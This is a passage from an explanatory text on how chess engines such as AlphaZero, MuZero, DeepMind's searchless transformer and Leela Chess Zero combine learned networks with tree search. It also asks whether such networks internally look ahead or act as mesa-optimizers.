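1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest selection score, then does the same in the next position, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
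2. **Expansion.** It adds that position to the tree, with an entry for each legal move.
3. **Evaluation.** It runs the network once on the new position. The policy fills in P for each move, and the value is the estimate of how good the position is. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead.
4. **Backup.** It carries the value back along the path to the current position, adding one to each n and updating each Q. The sign flips at every ply, because what is good for White is bad for Black.

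Older MCTS programs evaluated a new position by playing random moves to the end of the game, which is why the method is called "Monte Carlo". AlphaZero uses its network's evaluation instead of those random games, so the name is mostly historical.

The selection score of a move is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total number of visits to the position and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high probability under the policy but few visits. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows slowly while the search is busy elsewhere.

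Suppose that the search has made 100 visits and that c is 1.5, the value *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) uses for a small AlphaZero-style program.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The policy gave B a probability of only 5%, but its four visits went well, so the search examines B next. If that visit ends in a lost position, B's average falls to 0.30 and its score to 0.42, and the search returns to A. If B's average stays at 0.62, and we ignore moves other than A and B, the search visits B 51 times in a row before A's growing bonus brings it back to A.

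After the last simulation, the engine plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest Q, since a high average over two or three visits may be luck.

### Averages instead of minimax

In the earlier example position, White can take a knight with the rook but is then checkmated by rook to e1. Suppose the network rates the position after the capture as even, so the first visit returns 0. On the second visit, the search chooses a reply for Black. If it chooses rook to e1, the game is over and the rules give White −1. That reply now has a perfect average for Black, so nearly every later visit to the capture repeats it. After four visits, with values of 0, −1, −1 and −1, the capture's average is −0.75, which makes the search more likely to try White's other moves.

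Minimax would have scored the capture as lost once the search found the mate. MCTS takes longer to lower a move's score when there is a single strong reply, but a single bad estimate also distorts the score less. The 2017 preprint argues that a neural network's spurious errors, which minimax would amplify, tend to cancel out when the search averages over many positions. It offers this as a possible reason why MCTS suits neural networks, not as a separately tested result.

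### Why the search improves on the policy

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what the visit counts are approximating. As a search goes on, the share of visits that each move receives approaches the set of probabilities y that maximizes

Σ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value of a move drawn from y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far y is from the network's policy P. The weight λ is c√N divided by the sum of the number of visits and the number of legal moves, so it shrinks as the search gets longer. The solution is y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

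For example, the policy might give the two legal moves in a position probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, even though the second move is slightly better, with a Q of 0.6 against 0.5. If c is 1.5 and these values stay fixed, the formula gives the second move 21% of the first 100 simulations and 87% of the first 10,000. The search therefore mostly follows the policy at first, then mostly follows the values as it runs longer.

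The search therefore returns a better policy than the one it started with, as long as the values are roughly right. It works less well with few simulations per legal move, because visit shares are coarse fractions, some moves get no visits, and a good position found late has little effect on the counts. Grill and colleagues found that using the exact solution in place of the visit counts worked better, especially with small numbers of simulations, though they tested this on Atari games and continuous control tasks, not on chess.

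### The training loop

AlphaZero's network starts with random weights, so at first its policy and value are useless. Training repeats three steps:

1. The program plays games against itself, with 800 simulations before each move. It picks moves in proportion to their visits and adds some random noise to the policy at the root of each search, so that it also tries unusual moves.
2. For each position, it records the share of visits that each move received, π, and the eventual result of the game, z.
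3. It adjusts the network so that the policy p moves towards π and the value v moves towards z.

The quantity it minimizes in step 3 is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The squared term penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The sum is smallest when the policy equals the visit shares. The last term keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large, and k sets the strength of that term.

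In the example with moves A and B, suppose the search stops after B's 51 extra visits. B then has 55 of 151 visits, so its training target is 0.36, up from the 0.05 the policy had given it. After the network trains on this target, the search starts with B as a serious candidate in similar positions and can spend its simulations on what happens after B. The network can now produce in one pass part of what took the search 151 simulations to compute, which is called amortization. The improved network then guides the next search, so the process can repeat.

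The new information ultimately comes from the rules, which fix the result when a game ends. An earlier version of Braun's program shows why this matters. It saved computation by searching the late part of long games only briefly and leaving it out of the main training data. The program often failed to convert winning positions, and 27–32% of its games reached the length limit without a result. It filled in the missing results with estimates from shallow searches, which made the network worse at finishing games and led to more unfinished games. The problem went away after Braun restored fully searched endgames and made several other changes, so the effect of each change is unclear.

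Another of Braun's experiments suggests that the network learns most from positions where the search result differs from its own output. Braun trained a predictor to give easy positions a short search and hard ones a long search. With about the same total computation, the search results were closer to those of a very deep search, but networks trained on them were 60–100 Elo weaker. Braun's tentative explanation is that the short searches mostly reproduced the network's existing output, so it had little to learn from them.

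AlphaZero trained for about nine hours on 44 million games generated by 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on cheaper training, estimates that training such an engine likely costs tens of millions of dollars. Braun's final run took 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards and cost $43 in rent, not counting earlier experiments. The resulting engine is still much weaker than the best.

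### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same idea independently of DeepMind and named it *expert iteration*. A slow expert, the tree search, finds good moves in particular positions, and a fast apprentice, the network, learns to imitate the expert across all positions. The apprentice then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

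They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They trained a network to imitate an ordinary MCTS that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. One version of the network learned only which move the search chose, and another learned the share of visits each move received. The two versions predicted the chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit shares played 50 Elo better. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so the network can give up some accuracy in those positions to be more accurate where the choice matters.

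When trained on more data, the network alone roughly matched the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games. A search guided by the network beat the original search in 97% of games. Doubling the original search's simulations would have given a win rate of only 56%.

In ordinary imitation, the apprentice stops improving once it is as good as the expert, but in expert iteration the expert keeps improving. Apprentices from late in training comfortably beat earlier experts, so a network choosing moves in a single pass can outplay a full tree search guided by a worse network.

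### The match against Stockfish

In the main match of the 2018 paper, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of about 57%, or a lead of roughly 50 Elo. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero made up for this by using its network to concentrate on the most promising lines. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, which meant searching about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

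The conditions of the first match, reported in the 2017 preprint, were open to objection. AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and lost none, but each side had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time on easy moves for hard ones. Stockfish also had only one gigabyte for its transposition table. At the 70 million positions per second reported in the preprint, it would search 4.2 billion positions in a minute, leaving about a quarter of a byte for each.

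The 2018 match addressed some of these objections. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC championship. In further matches, AlphaZero also beat a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

The hardware still differed. AlphaZero used four of Google's chips as well as 44 processor cores, and Stockfish could not have used such chips. There is no neutral way to equalize the hardware, so different machines might have changed the margin. DeepMind also ran the matches itself.

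The bigger difficulty in using the match to compare search methods is that the engines also differed in how they evaluated positions. AlphaZero used MCTS with a learned evaluation, while Stockfish used alpha-beta with a hand-written one. Silver and colleagues concluded that the result called into question the belief that alpha-beta is inherently superior in chess. That is fair, but the match gives no reason to think alpha-beta is inferior either. Stockfish has since combined alpha-beta with a learned evaluation and regularly finishes ahead of Leela.

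### Trading training against search

If a network can learn to imitate a search, more training should make it possible to search less. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this tradeoff in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved snapshots during training, and had some of the 9×9 snapshots play using search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

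Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program use about one-fifteenth of the compute during play without getting weaker. If the network stayed the same size, this would shrink the search tree from 150 positions to 10. The trade-off held until the tree contained only one position, meaning the program did no search.

Jones had expected a little extra computation during play to replace much more computation in training, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. The explanation Jones settled on is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play over the whole range of positions.

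In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated and extended the Hex experiment for the research group Epoch AI. They found that how much search extra training can replace depends on how strong the program already is. Ten times as much training replaced about 40 times as much search in weak programs, while strong programs needed about 40 times as much training to replace 13 times as much search. Close to perfect play, training could no longer replace search, because the program needed a larger search tree and not just a bigger network.

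Braun found similar results in chess after compressing the final network into one with about a thirteenth as many parameters. With 100,000 simulations per move, the small network was rated 2,873, about the same as the full network with 1,000 (2,925). More search can make up for a weaker network, but at that level it takes about a hundred times as much.

Other work has measured the training side alone. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found that AlphaZero's strength in Connect Four and Pentago follows a power law in network size and in training compute, with nearly identical exponents for the two games. Each further tenfold increase in either quantity adds about as many Elo points as the last. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) added curves for network size in checkers and Oware, and these curves follow power laws at least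 in part.

Language models show a similar trade-off. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used the board-game results to examine whether search at run time is a fundamentally new ability or one that more training could also provide, and noted that there was little evidence from language models at the time. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* later compared models on a set of hard science questions. To match the score of a model with ten times its training compute, a model had to write about 1.6 million tokens (short pieces of text), 14 times as many as the 111,000 the larger model needed. That ratio is close to Jones's figure, but the match may be a coincidence, because writing out reasoning is a different process from building a search tree.

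### MuZero: searching with a learned model

AlphaZero learned its policy and value, but its search still used the rules of chess to work out what position each move leads to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learned a model to use in place of those rules during search. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers. Another takes this list and a possible move, and returns a new list. The search runs over these lists, which need not correspond to real board positions as long as they lead to accurate predictions of policy, value and reward.

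MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess. But its search uses a learned model, so it can be wrong about what a move does, a mistake that Stockfish and AlphaZero hardly ever make. On Atari video games, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues thought might be due to errors in the model. MuZero also played Atari well using its policy alone, which they took to suggest that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

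That phrase leaves open whether the policy had learned to search or only to recognize the moves that a search would pick. The policy's strong play without tree search is consistent with both explanations, and so are the exchange rates from Hex.

### Where the optimization sits

AlphaZero as a whole is an optimizer in the mechanistic sense. But the search code, the network and the training loop all affect which move it chooses, and it is less obvious which of them does the optimizing.

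The search code fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition most directly, but it is short and general, and DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go. If the network gave every legal move the same probability and every unfinished position a value of 0, the search would still find short forced mates, because the rules define the result of checkmate. Otherwise it would have no basis for choosing between moves.

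Besides supplying scores, the network provides the policy, which affects the answer MCTS reaches. In alpha-beta search, by contrast, the order in which the program tries moves affects its speed but not the value it finds at a given depth. If AlphaZero's policy gives a move a probability of 0.1%, the search starts that move with a value 0.3 below the favourite's, and c is 1.5, the search does not try the move until it has run about 40,000 simulations. So although the search can in principle reach any continuation, in practice it chooses among those to which the network gives enough probability.

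AlphaZero's training loop contains two optimizers. An outer process adjusts the network's weights, and its targets come partly from an inner process, the tree search, which optimizes one move at a time. The network therefore learns to copy the output of a search, whereas a base optimizer is usually pictured as only rewarding good results. A network that did some searching of its own might well be good at this task, but one that relied on a large store of learned patterns might be too.

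After training, the engine plays just as well with the training loop switched off. During a game, the search code compares moves, relying on knowledge that is mostly in the network. The engine's strength depends on the two working together, so dividing the credit any further makes little sense. Like Stockfish, the engine as a whole is not a mesa-optimizer. The network would be one if it ran its own search towards an objective it represents, and experiments on Leela's network bear on whether it does.

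### The three questions for the full engine

AlphaZero clearly compares possible futures at run time, though the network has a large say in which ones.

AlphaZero's objective is only partly separate from the rest of the system. The network outputs the value as a single number, so someone could reverse its sign, along with the scores for finished games. But the policy would still favour good moves, and a short search would mostly follow it. Only a long search would reliably find ways to lose. The policy and value also share most of the network, so there is no clean way to remove one without affecting the other. Changing the objective before training is much easier. If someone reversed the results the training loop records and the scores the search gives finished games, the same code would learn to play for a loss.

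What the value predicts also differs from what people want from the engine. During training, z is the result of a game AlphaZero played against itself, so the value estimates how a position would turn out between two copies of AlphaZero. The result may be different against a weaker player who is easy to confuse.

More run-time computation improves AlphaZero's play, with diminishing returns. Braun's network had a rating of 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Its rating was 1,658 when it played the move its policy ranked highest, without any search.

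## Networks that choose a move without search

Braun's small engine lost about 800 Elo when it played the move its policy rated highest instead of running 100 simulations. But networks of that kind are trained to guide a search, so the drop may be poor evidence of how well a network could play if it were trained to play without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on a large scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They used Stockfish to score billions of moves, trained networks to predict the scores, and then used the networks to choose moves without search.

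### Doing the searching in advance

Training a network to reproduce a chess engine's estimates amortizes the search, since all the searching is done before the game. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its output as close as possible to those estimates, on average over a large collection of positions. Because training optimizes only this average, it doesn't guarantee a good estimate in any particular position. An engine that searches can examine an unusual position by playing out moves from it, but the network can use only what carries over from its training positions.

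Stockfish's evaluation network is also amortized, but the engine's search corrects many of its mistakes. When a network plays without search, nothing corrects its mistakes before it moves.

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess. They used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in each position, at 50 milliseconds per move. The resulting 15.3 billion move scores form the core of a public dataset called ChessBench. The scoring would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on a single processor.

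The team converted each Stockfish score c, in centipawns, to a winning percentage with the formula

100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · c))

and divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins. The networks that predict scores output a probability for each bin. All the networks are *transformers*, the type of network behind language models, and they read the position as a string of 77 characters. The largest has 270 million parameters.

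There were three training targets, and each gives a different kind of player:

- **Action values.** The network takes a position and a move and predicts Stockfish's score for that move. The player runs it once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected score.
- **State values.** The network takes a position and predicts Stockfish's score for it. The player runs it on every position that a legal move leads to and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
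- **Best move**, also called behavioural cloning. The network takes a position and predicts which move Stockfish scored highest. The player runs it once.

The 270M network, and the other two in the main results, predict action values.

These networks can't be lookup tables like the rook-ending program, because almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzle positions in the test set also appeared in the training data, yet the 270M network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. Each puzzle has one clearly winning line, and solving it means finding every move of that line. The network therefore generalizes to new positions, but these results don't show whether it does so by working through continuations or by recognizing patterns.

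In experiments with a smaller network, giving Stockfish ten times as long to score each move did not improve accuracy. The network solved 84.0% of a smaller set of puzzles when Stockfish had the usual 50 milliseconds per move and 83.3% when it had 500. At that size, the network's capacity to learn, rather than the quality of Stockfish's scores, seems to have limited its accuracy. The choice of positions mattered much more. Sampling positions as often as they occur in real games, so that common openings were repeated many times, lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 49.9%.

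### Is scoring every legal move a search?

Ruoss and colleagues describe their three players as using no explicit search, but two of them compare scores for every legal move, which closely resembles a one-ply search.

The state-value player works like the program imagined earlier, which ran a network on each of the 17 positions White could reach in the knight example. This is minimax with a depth of one and a learned evaluation, so it only just counts as search. Monroe and Chalmers (2024) say in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* that such players emulate "a search of depth 1".

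The action-value player also runs its network 17 times, but each time the input is the current position plus the name of a move. The program never computes the resulting position. Whether this is search depends on whether naming a move counts as generating a continuation, and the answer matters little. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small versions on equal amounts of data, the action-value player finished 252 Elo ahead of the best-move player and the state-value player finished 264 ahead. The 12 Elo difference between the two is well within the error margins.

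The best-move network was about 250 points weaker than the state-value player, which compares moves one ply ahead, but it also learned from poorer information. Its training data showed which move ranked first, but not whether the others were nearly as good or lost at once. Ruoss and colleagues think this may explain much of the gap, so the 250 points can't be attributed solely to comparing moves one ply ahead.

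One ply of comparison can't by itself account for grandmaster-like play. To avoid taking the knight in the example, a one-ply player needs a network that gives the capture a low score, even though the reply that justifies the score lies beyond that ply. In all three players, any foresight past the first move has to come from the network.

### What the missing search costs

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between their networks, Stockfish, and versions of AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. Without search, the policy versions run the network once and play the move given the highest probability. The value versions score the position after each legal move.

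| Network | Policy only | Value, every legal move | Search, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| 270M transformer | – | 2299 | – |

The Stockfish teacher, given 50 milliseconds per legal move, reached a rating of 2711, which was 412 points above the network trained to predict its scores. Increasing the network's size had helped, since the version with 9 million parameters reached only 2025, but Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether further scaling would close the remaining gap.

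The rows for AlphaZero and Leela are better evidence about the effect of search, because the network stays the same and only the way it is used changes. Leela with 400 simulations is 566 Elo points stronger than its policy alone. By the Elo formula, the policy alone should score about 3.7 points in a 100-game match against the version with search.

How much strength extra computation adds depends on how it is used. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the value player runs Leela's network about 30 times and gains 126 points over a single run. Going from 30 runs to 400 adds another 440. Per doubling of computation, that is roughly 26 points for the first step and 118 for the second. The comparison is crude, since the players also use different outputs of the network, but the difference is plausible because the value player spends the same effort on every move, including the hopeless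 ones, and never looks at a reply. Stockfish shows a similar effect. The teacher had to spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position. Stockfish was 224 points stronger when it could divide the 1.5 seconds freely among the moves.

The transformer compared better with the other engines on puzzles than in whole games. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search (95.6%), although it was 171 points weaker than AlphaZero in games. Leela's policy solved only 88.6% but was about as strong as the transformer in the tournament.

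### Won positions without a plan

One weakness of the DeepMind player is that its training data leaves out the distance to a forced mate, which a search can provide in addition to good moves. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it outputs the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score, and the team recorded all such cases as a 100% chance of winning. The highest of the 128 bins begins at about 99.2%, which the conversion formula equates to a lead of some 13 pawns. A mate in three, a mate in five and a lead of more than 13 pawns with no mate in sight therefore all fall in the same bin.

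In one game against a human, the 9M network had a mate in three but played a move that led to a mate in five. The slower mate would still win if the network carried it out, but the network has no memory of the line it was following, so it can switch between winning lines until it makes a mistake or the game is drawn. The two-ply program had the same problem in the rook ending, though the transformer's scores are flat because of how the team labelled the data. A deep enough search would find the mate and play it in both cases.

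The team addressed this by using Stockfish's search. If the network and Stockfish both gave the network's top five moves a winning chance above 99%, Stockfish chose among them. The team also added a check for draws by repetition, which the network can't detect because its input contains only the current position. If a move would repeat a position for the third time, the program set that move's winning chance to 50%. The player that earned ratings on Lichess therefore played without search for most of the game, with some help from Stockfish at the end.

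### How strong is 2895?

On Lichess, the 270M player reached a blitz rating of 2895 over 174 games when it accepted games only from humans, and 2299 over 228 games when it played almost entirely against other bots. Since these ratings for the same program differ by 596 points, at least one of them is a poor guide to its general strength.

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations but did not test which matters most. Humans tend to resign lost positions, whereas bots play on and sometimes benefit when the network fails to win. Humans and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so the two groups' ratings may have drifted apart. The network also makes occasional tactical errors, which bots may punish more severely than humans do.

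The tournament ratings depend on the same choice, because the team set the scale by giving the 270M player a rating of 2299. If they had used 2895 instead, every rating in the table would be 596 points higher, and the gaps between players would be the same.

The ratings of Leela's policy have also varied widely. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, ran it as a Lichess bot, which was rated 2306 at bullet (the fastest time control), 2099 at blitz and 2237 at rapid. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, cite another Lichess bot, which used a slightly smaller Leela policy and was rated above 2600 at both blitz and rapid. It seems most likely that the ratings differ because the bots played different opponents.

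An early version of the DeepMind paper had "grandmaster-level" in its title, and people objected. The forum post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* pointed out that grandmasters need a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation. It guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points higher than FIDE ones, which would still put the network's Lichess rating of 2895 above 2500. But the difference may grow at the top, since Magnus Carlsen's peak on Lichess is 500 points above his FIDE peak, and subtracting 500 from 2895 leaves about 2400. The post also questioned what sort of people the network had played, because most human players on Lichess never challenge a bot.

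Members of the DeepMind team replied in the comments that their bot had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against humans of all levels. They said many of the apparently weak opponents were strong players using second accounts. The post's author accepted this and added a note at the top saying that the bot was as good as described.

Those results don't answer a commenter's point that blitz suits a player that doesn't search, since more time would improve a human's play but not the network's. Partly for this reason, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) use "master" instead of "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. They note that nobody has evaluated any of these networks at the slow time controls of classical chess, which would be necessary to settle the claim. In the published paper, Ruoss and colleagues restrict the claim to play against humans. "Grandmaster-level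 at online blitz" seems fair on this evidence, but any stronger claim would be a guess.

### The comparison with Leela

Another complaint in the forum post was that the paper didn't mention Leela's newer networks. Leela's developers had been working on transformers for about two years by then, and they responded with their own test. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) reports results on puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. Leela's latest networks beat the 270M transformer when both scored every legal move. The newest, BT4, was more accurate with a single run of its policy than the transformer was when scoring every move. The developers copied DeepMind's figures from a chart and used their own sample of puzzles, so small differences would mean little, but they describe the lead as significant.

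Ruoss and colleagues added Leela to the published version of their paper and conceded that its networks get higher ratings without search than their own. They argue that the two projects have different goals. Leela's developers want to build the strongest engine they can, so they adapt the network to chess, whereas the DeepMind team wanted to know how well a standard transformer can approximate a search algorithm.

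The published paper describes the Leela network it tested, T82, as convolutional. Jenner et al. and Sandmann et al., who studied T82's internals, describe it as a transformer. If these were two different networks, the ratings in the table would not apply to the one used in the interpretability experiments.

T82 is a transformer. Jenner and colleagues give its full name, T82-768x15x24h, and list 15 layers, 768 numbers for each square, 24 attention heads per layer and 109 million parameters. Leela's older convolutional networks have no attention heads. Both Jenner's team and Ruoss's say they got T82 from the *Best Networks* page of Leela's website. That page lists T82 with 768 under "Filters" and 15 under "Blocks", headings that suit a convolutional network, but it lists BT4, which is certainly a transformer, under the same headings. Ruoss and colleagues say they could find no full description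 of T82 when they wrote, so they probably inferred its type from this table.

T82's policy is also about as strong as the Leela policy from the DeepMind paper. Sandmann and colleagues measured it at 2268 in a tournament where they fixed the Leela policy at 2292. So the 566-point gap between playing with and without search applies to the same kind of network that the interpretability papers study.

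### Squares as tokens

Older Leela networks, like AlphaZero's, are convolutional, so each layer updates a square using only the squares next to it. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that this is awkward in chess because information about a bishop on h8 needs at least seven layers to reach a1, though the bishop can get there in one move.

A transformer represents its input as a series of *tokens*, each with its own list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets each token use information from any other. The tokens are pieces of words in a language model and the 64 squares of the board in Leela's transformers. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design.

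How much square i draws on square j depends on a score,

e(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d + g(i, j)

where q(i) and k(j) are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the two squares' current contents. The extra term g depends on a compressed summary of the whole board. It lets the network strengthen the link between squares that are, say, a rook's move apart, and weaken it when pawns block the position. Each layer contains many *attention heads*, which compute such scores separately, and many of them end up following the movement of one type of piece.

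The policy works in a similar way. For every pair of squares, the network multiplies a list of numbers computed from the starting square by one computed from the destination to score the move between them. In the example position, the score for pawn to h3 comes from the final contents of h2 and h3. Promotions need a small addition, because one pair of squares can stand for four different moves. After removing illegal moves, the program turns the scores into probabilities. T82 also computes its policy from pairs of squares, which makes it much easier to study than a network that spreads each move over all its tokens, because a researcher knows where to look for information about a particular move.

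Monroe and colleagues tested a network of this design with 191 million parameters, using the DeepMind team's puzzles and rating scale.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| 270M transformer, value | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Convolutional Leela, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
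| Convolutional Leela, value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

The Chessformer policy runs once per move and is rated 75 points above DeepMind's 270M transformer, with about a fifty-sixth of the computation. Each rating has a margin of error of around 36 points, so the lead is probably real but not certain. Some of it may come from better training data, since Chessformer learned from Leela's searches and the DeepMind network learned from brief Stockfish searches.

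Monroe and colleagues also replaced the convolutional network in the full Leela engine, which uses search, with the new one. The engine gained between 105 and 112 Elo, depending on the thinking time, much less than the 278 points that separate the two policies without search. The two figures come from different tests, and top engines draw more of their games, which compresses ratings. Still, a smaller gain is what one would expect if search makes up for some of a weaker network's faults.

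In some positions, a single run of a network does better than an enormous search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game against Stockfish in which Leela, in a lost position, set up a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break through. Their largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and put the chance of a draw at 76%. Stockfish, after searching 11 billion positions, rated itself 7 pawns ahead, and it continued to evaluate the position as winning for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to showcase their network, but it does show that amortized judgement can be more than a weaker approximation of search. The opponent can't make progress against a fortress, so searching further ahead yields no new information, and recognizing the pattern helps more.

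### Training a network to play alone

Leela's policy is trained to predict how a search will divide its visits among the possible moves. Miłosz and colleagues argue that this is the wrong training target for a network that will play without search, for two reasons. First, the most visited move is only a rough guide to the move that wins most often without search. Second, the training games come from a player that searches. A player without search makes different mistakes, so it will reach positions that the training data covers poorly.

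They took BT4 and trained it for another 2,000 steps on games it played against itself, with one run of the policy per move and no tree search. After each move a from position s to position s′, they calculated

A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

where v is the network's estimate of the score for the side to move. Because it is the opponent's turn in s′, 1 − v(s′) is the estimate for the player who has just moved. If A is positive, the move turned out better than expected and training makes it more likely. In effect, the policy learns what a one-ply comparison of values would have recommended, so that it no longer has to make the comparison.

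A policy trained only in this way soon plays the same line every time and stops discovering anything new. One version put 99.9% of its probability on a single opening sequence. The main method therefore adds a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy to the new one. This penalty becomes large if the new policy gives almost no probability to a move that had substantial probability under the original.

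The gains were small. The best version was 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo stronger than the original and scored 52% in a direct match of 1,000 games. As Miłosz and colleagues say, it was the best of many versions they tried, so luck probably accounts for part of the lead. Accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.7%.

In a control experiment, the same original network was trained for the same number of steps on puzzle solutions only, excluding the test puzzles. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, more than any other version, but its rating fell by 258 points. Against the original network, it won 169 games, drew 101 and lost 730.

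Miłosz and colleagues attribute the collapse to the choice of training positions. Every puzzle has a winning move, but most positions in a real game don't, so a network trained only on puzzles has had no practice at choosing a move when none wins. This is the weakness of amortization again, because training makes a network good at the kinds of positions it trained on. Most experiments on the inside of Leela's network also use puzzles, so their findings may be true of sharp tactical positions but much less true of ordinary play.

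The original network, which does not search, is less reliable at solving forced mates the longer they are. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Some of this decline occurs because a longer mate requires more correct moves in a row. But if a mate in five becomes a typical mate in four after the correct first move, the network must be finding that first move only about 75% of the time. An engine that searches far enough to reach the mate finds it at any of these lengths.

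### The three questions

These players cannot use extra run-time computation to play better. A policy player runs its network once per move, and a value player stops after scoring every legal move. Improving play with the same network requires adding a search, which raised T82's rating by 566 points with only 400 simulations. Training had therefore not captured everything a search could add, even though T82 had learned from the results of searches.

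Whether the objective is separate depends on the player. Changing one line of code in an action-value player, so that it picks the lowest score instead of the highest, would make it blunder as badly as it can on every move. It could do this well because it trained on the scores of bad moves as well as good ones. It would still be worse at losing than a player trained to lose, because its scores estimate the result when both sides play well afterwards, so they don't show which positions are easiest to lose from.

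A policy has no line of code that sets its aim, so someone has to retrain it to give it a different one. One could play its least likely move, but a network trained only to predict the best move is a poor guide to the order of the rest. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well their small networks' rankings of all legal moves agreed with Stockfish's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The best-move network scored 0.116, and the state-value network, trained on about the same amount of data, scored 0.215.

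At run time, the value players compare possible futures one ply ahead. The code around a policy does not compare futures at all, so any comparison must happen inside the network, within a fixed number of layers.

The ratings don't show whether that happens. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, but they measured how well the network predicts the algorithm's *output*. A network could do that by carrying out some of the same steps or by using a quite different method.

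They ran one experiment that bears on the question, varying the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. If each layer carried out one step of a search, deeper networks might be able to look further ahead. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. These results show no sign of a search that deepens with every added layer, but they are weak evidence either way, because the deeper networks also had narrower layers and the results were erratic among the shallow networks, where 2 layers did better than 4. Finding out how a policy arrives at its move requires looking at what the layers compute.

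## Evidence that Leela's network looks ahead

A network's playing strength doesn't show how it chooses its moves. Jenner and colleagues studied T82, the Leela transformer that gains 566 Elo when it plays with a search. They examined the network without its usual tree search, looking for internal signs that it represents future moves and uses them to choose its current move.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" calls each ply a "move", as do later papers on Leela. The *first move* is the one the network has to choose, the *second* is the opponent's reply, and the *third* is the network's next move. A move's *target square* is the square where the piece lands.

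### The knight sacrifice

In the paper's main example, White has a queen on b3, a rook on d4 and a knight on f4, and Black's king is in the corner on h8. White wins by moving the knight to g6, with check. The queen covers g8, so the king can't step aside, and Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the pawn on h7. The capture opens the h-file. The rook then moves along the fourth rank, which the knight had been blocking, and gives checkmate on h4.

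The knight move gives away a piece, and only the rook move two plies later justifies it. T82 still gives the knight move a probability of 70.7%, according to Sandmann and colleagues. The experiments test whether the rook's arrival on h4 affects that choice.

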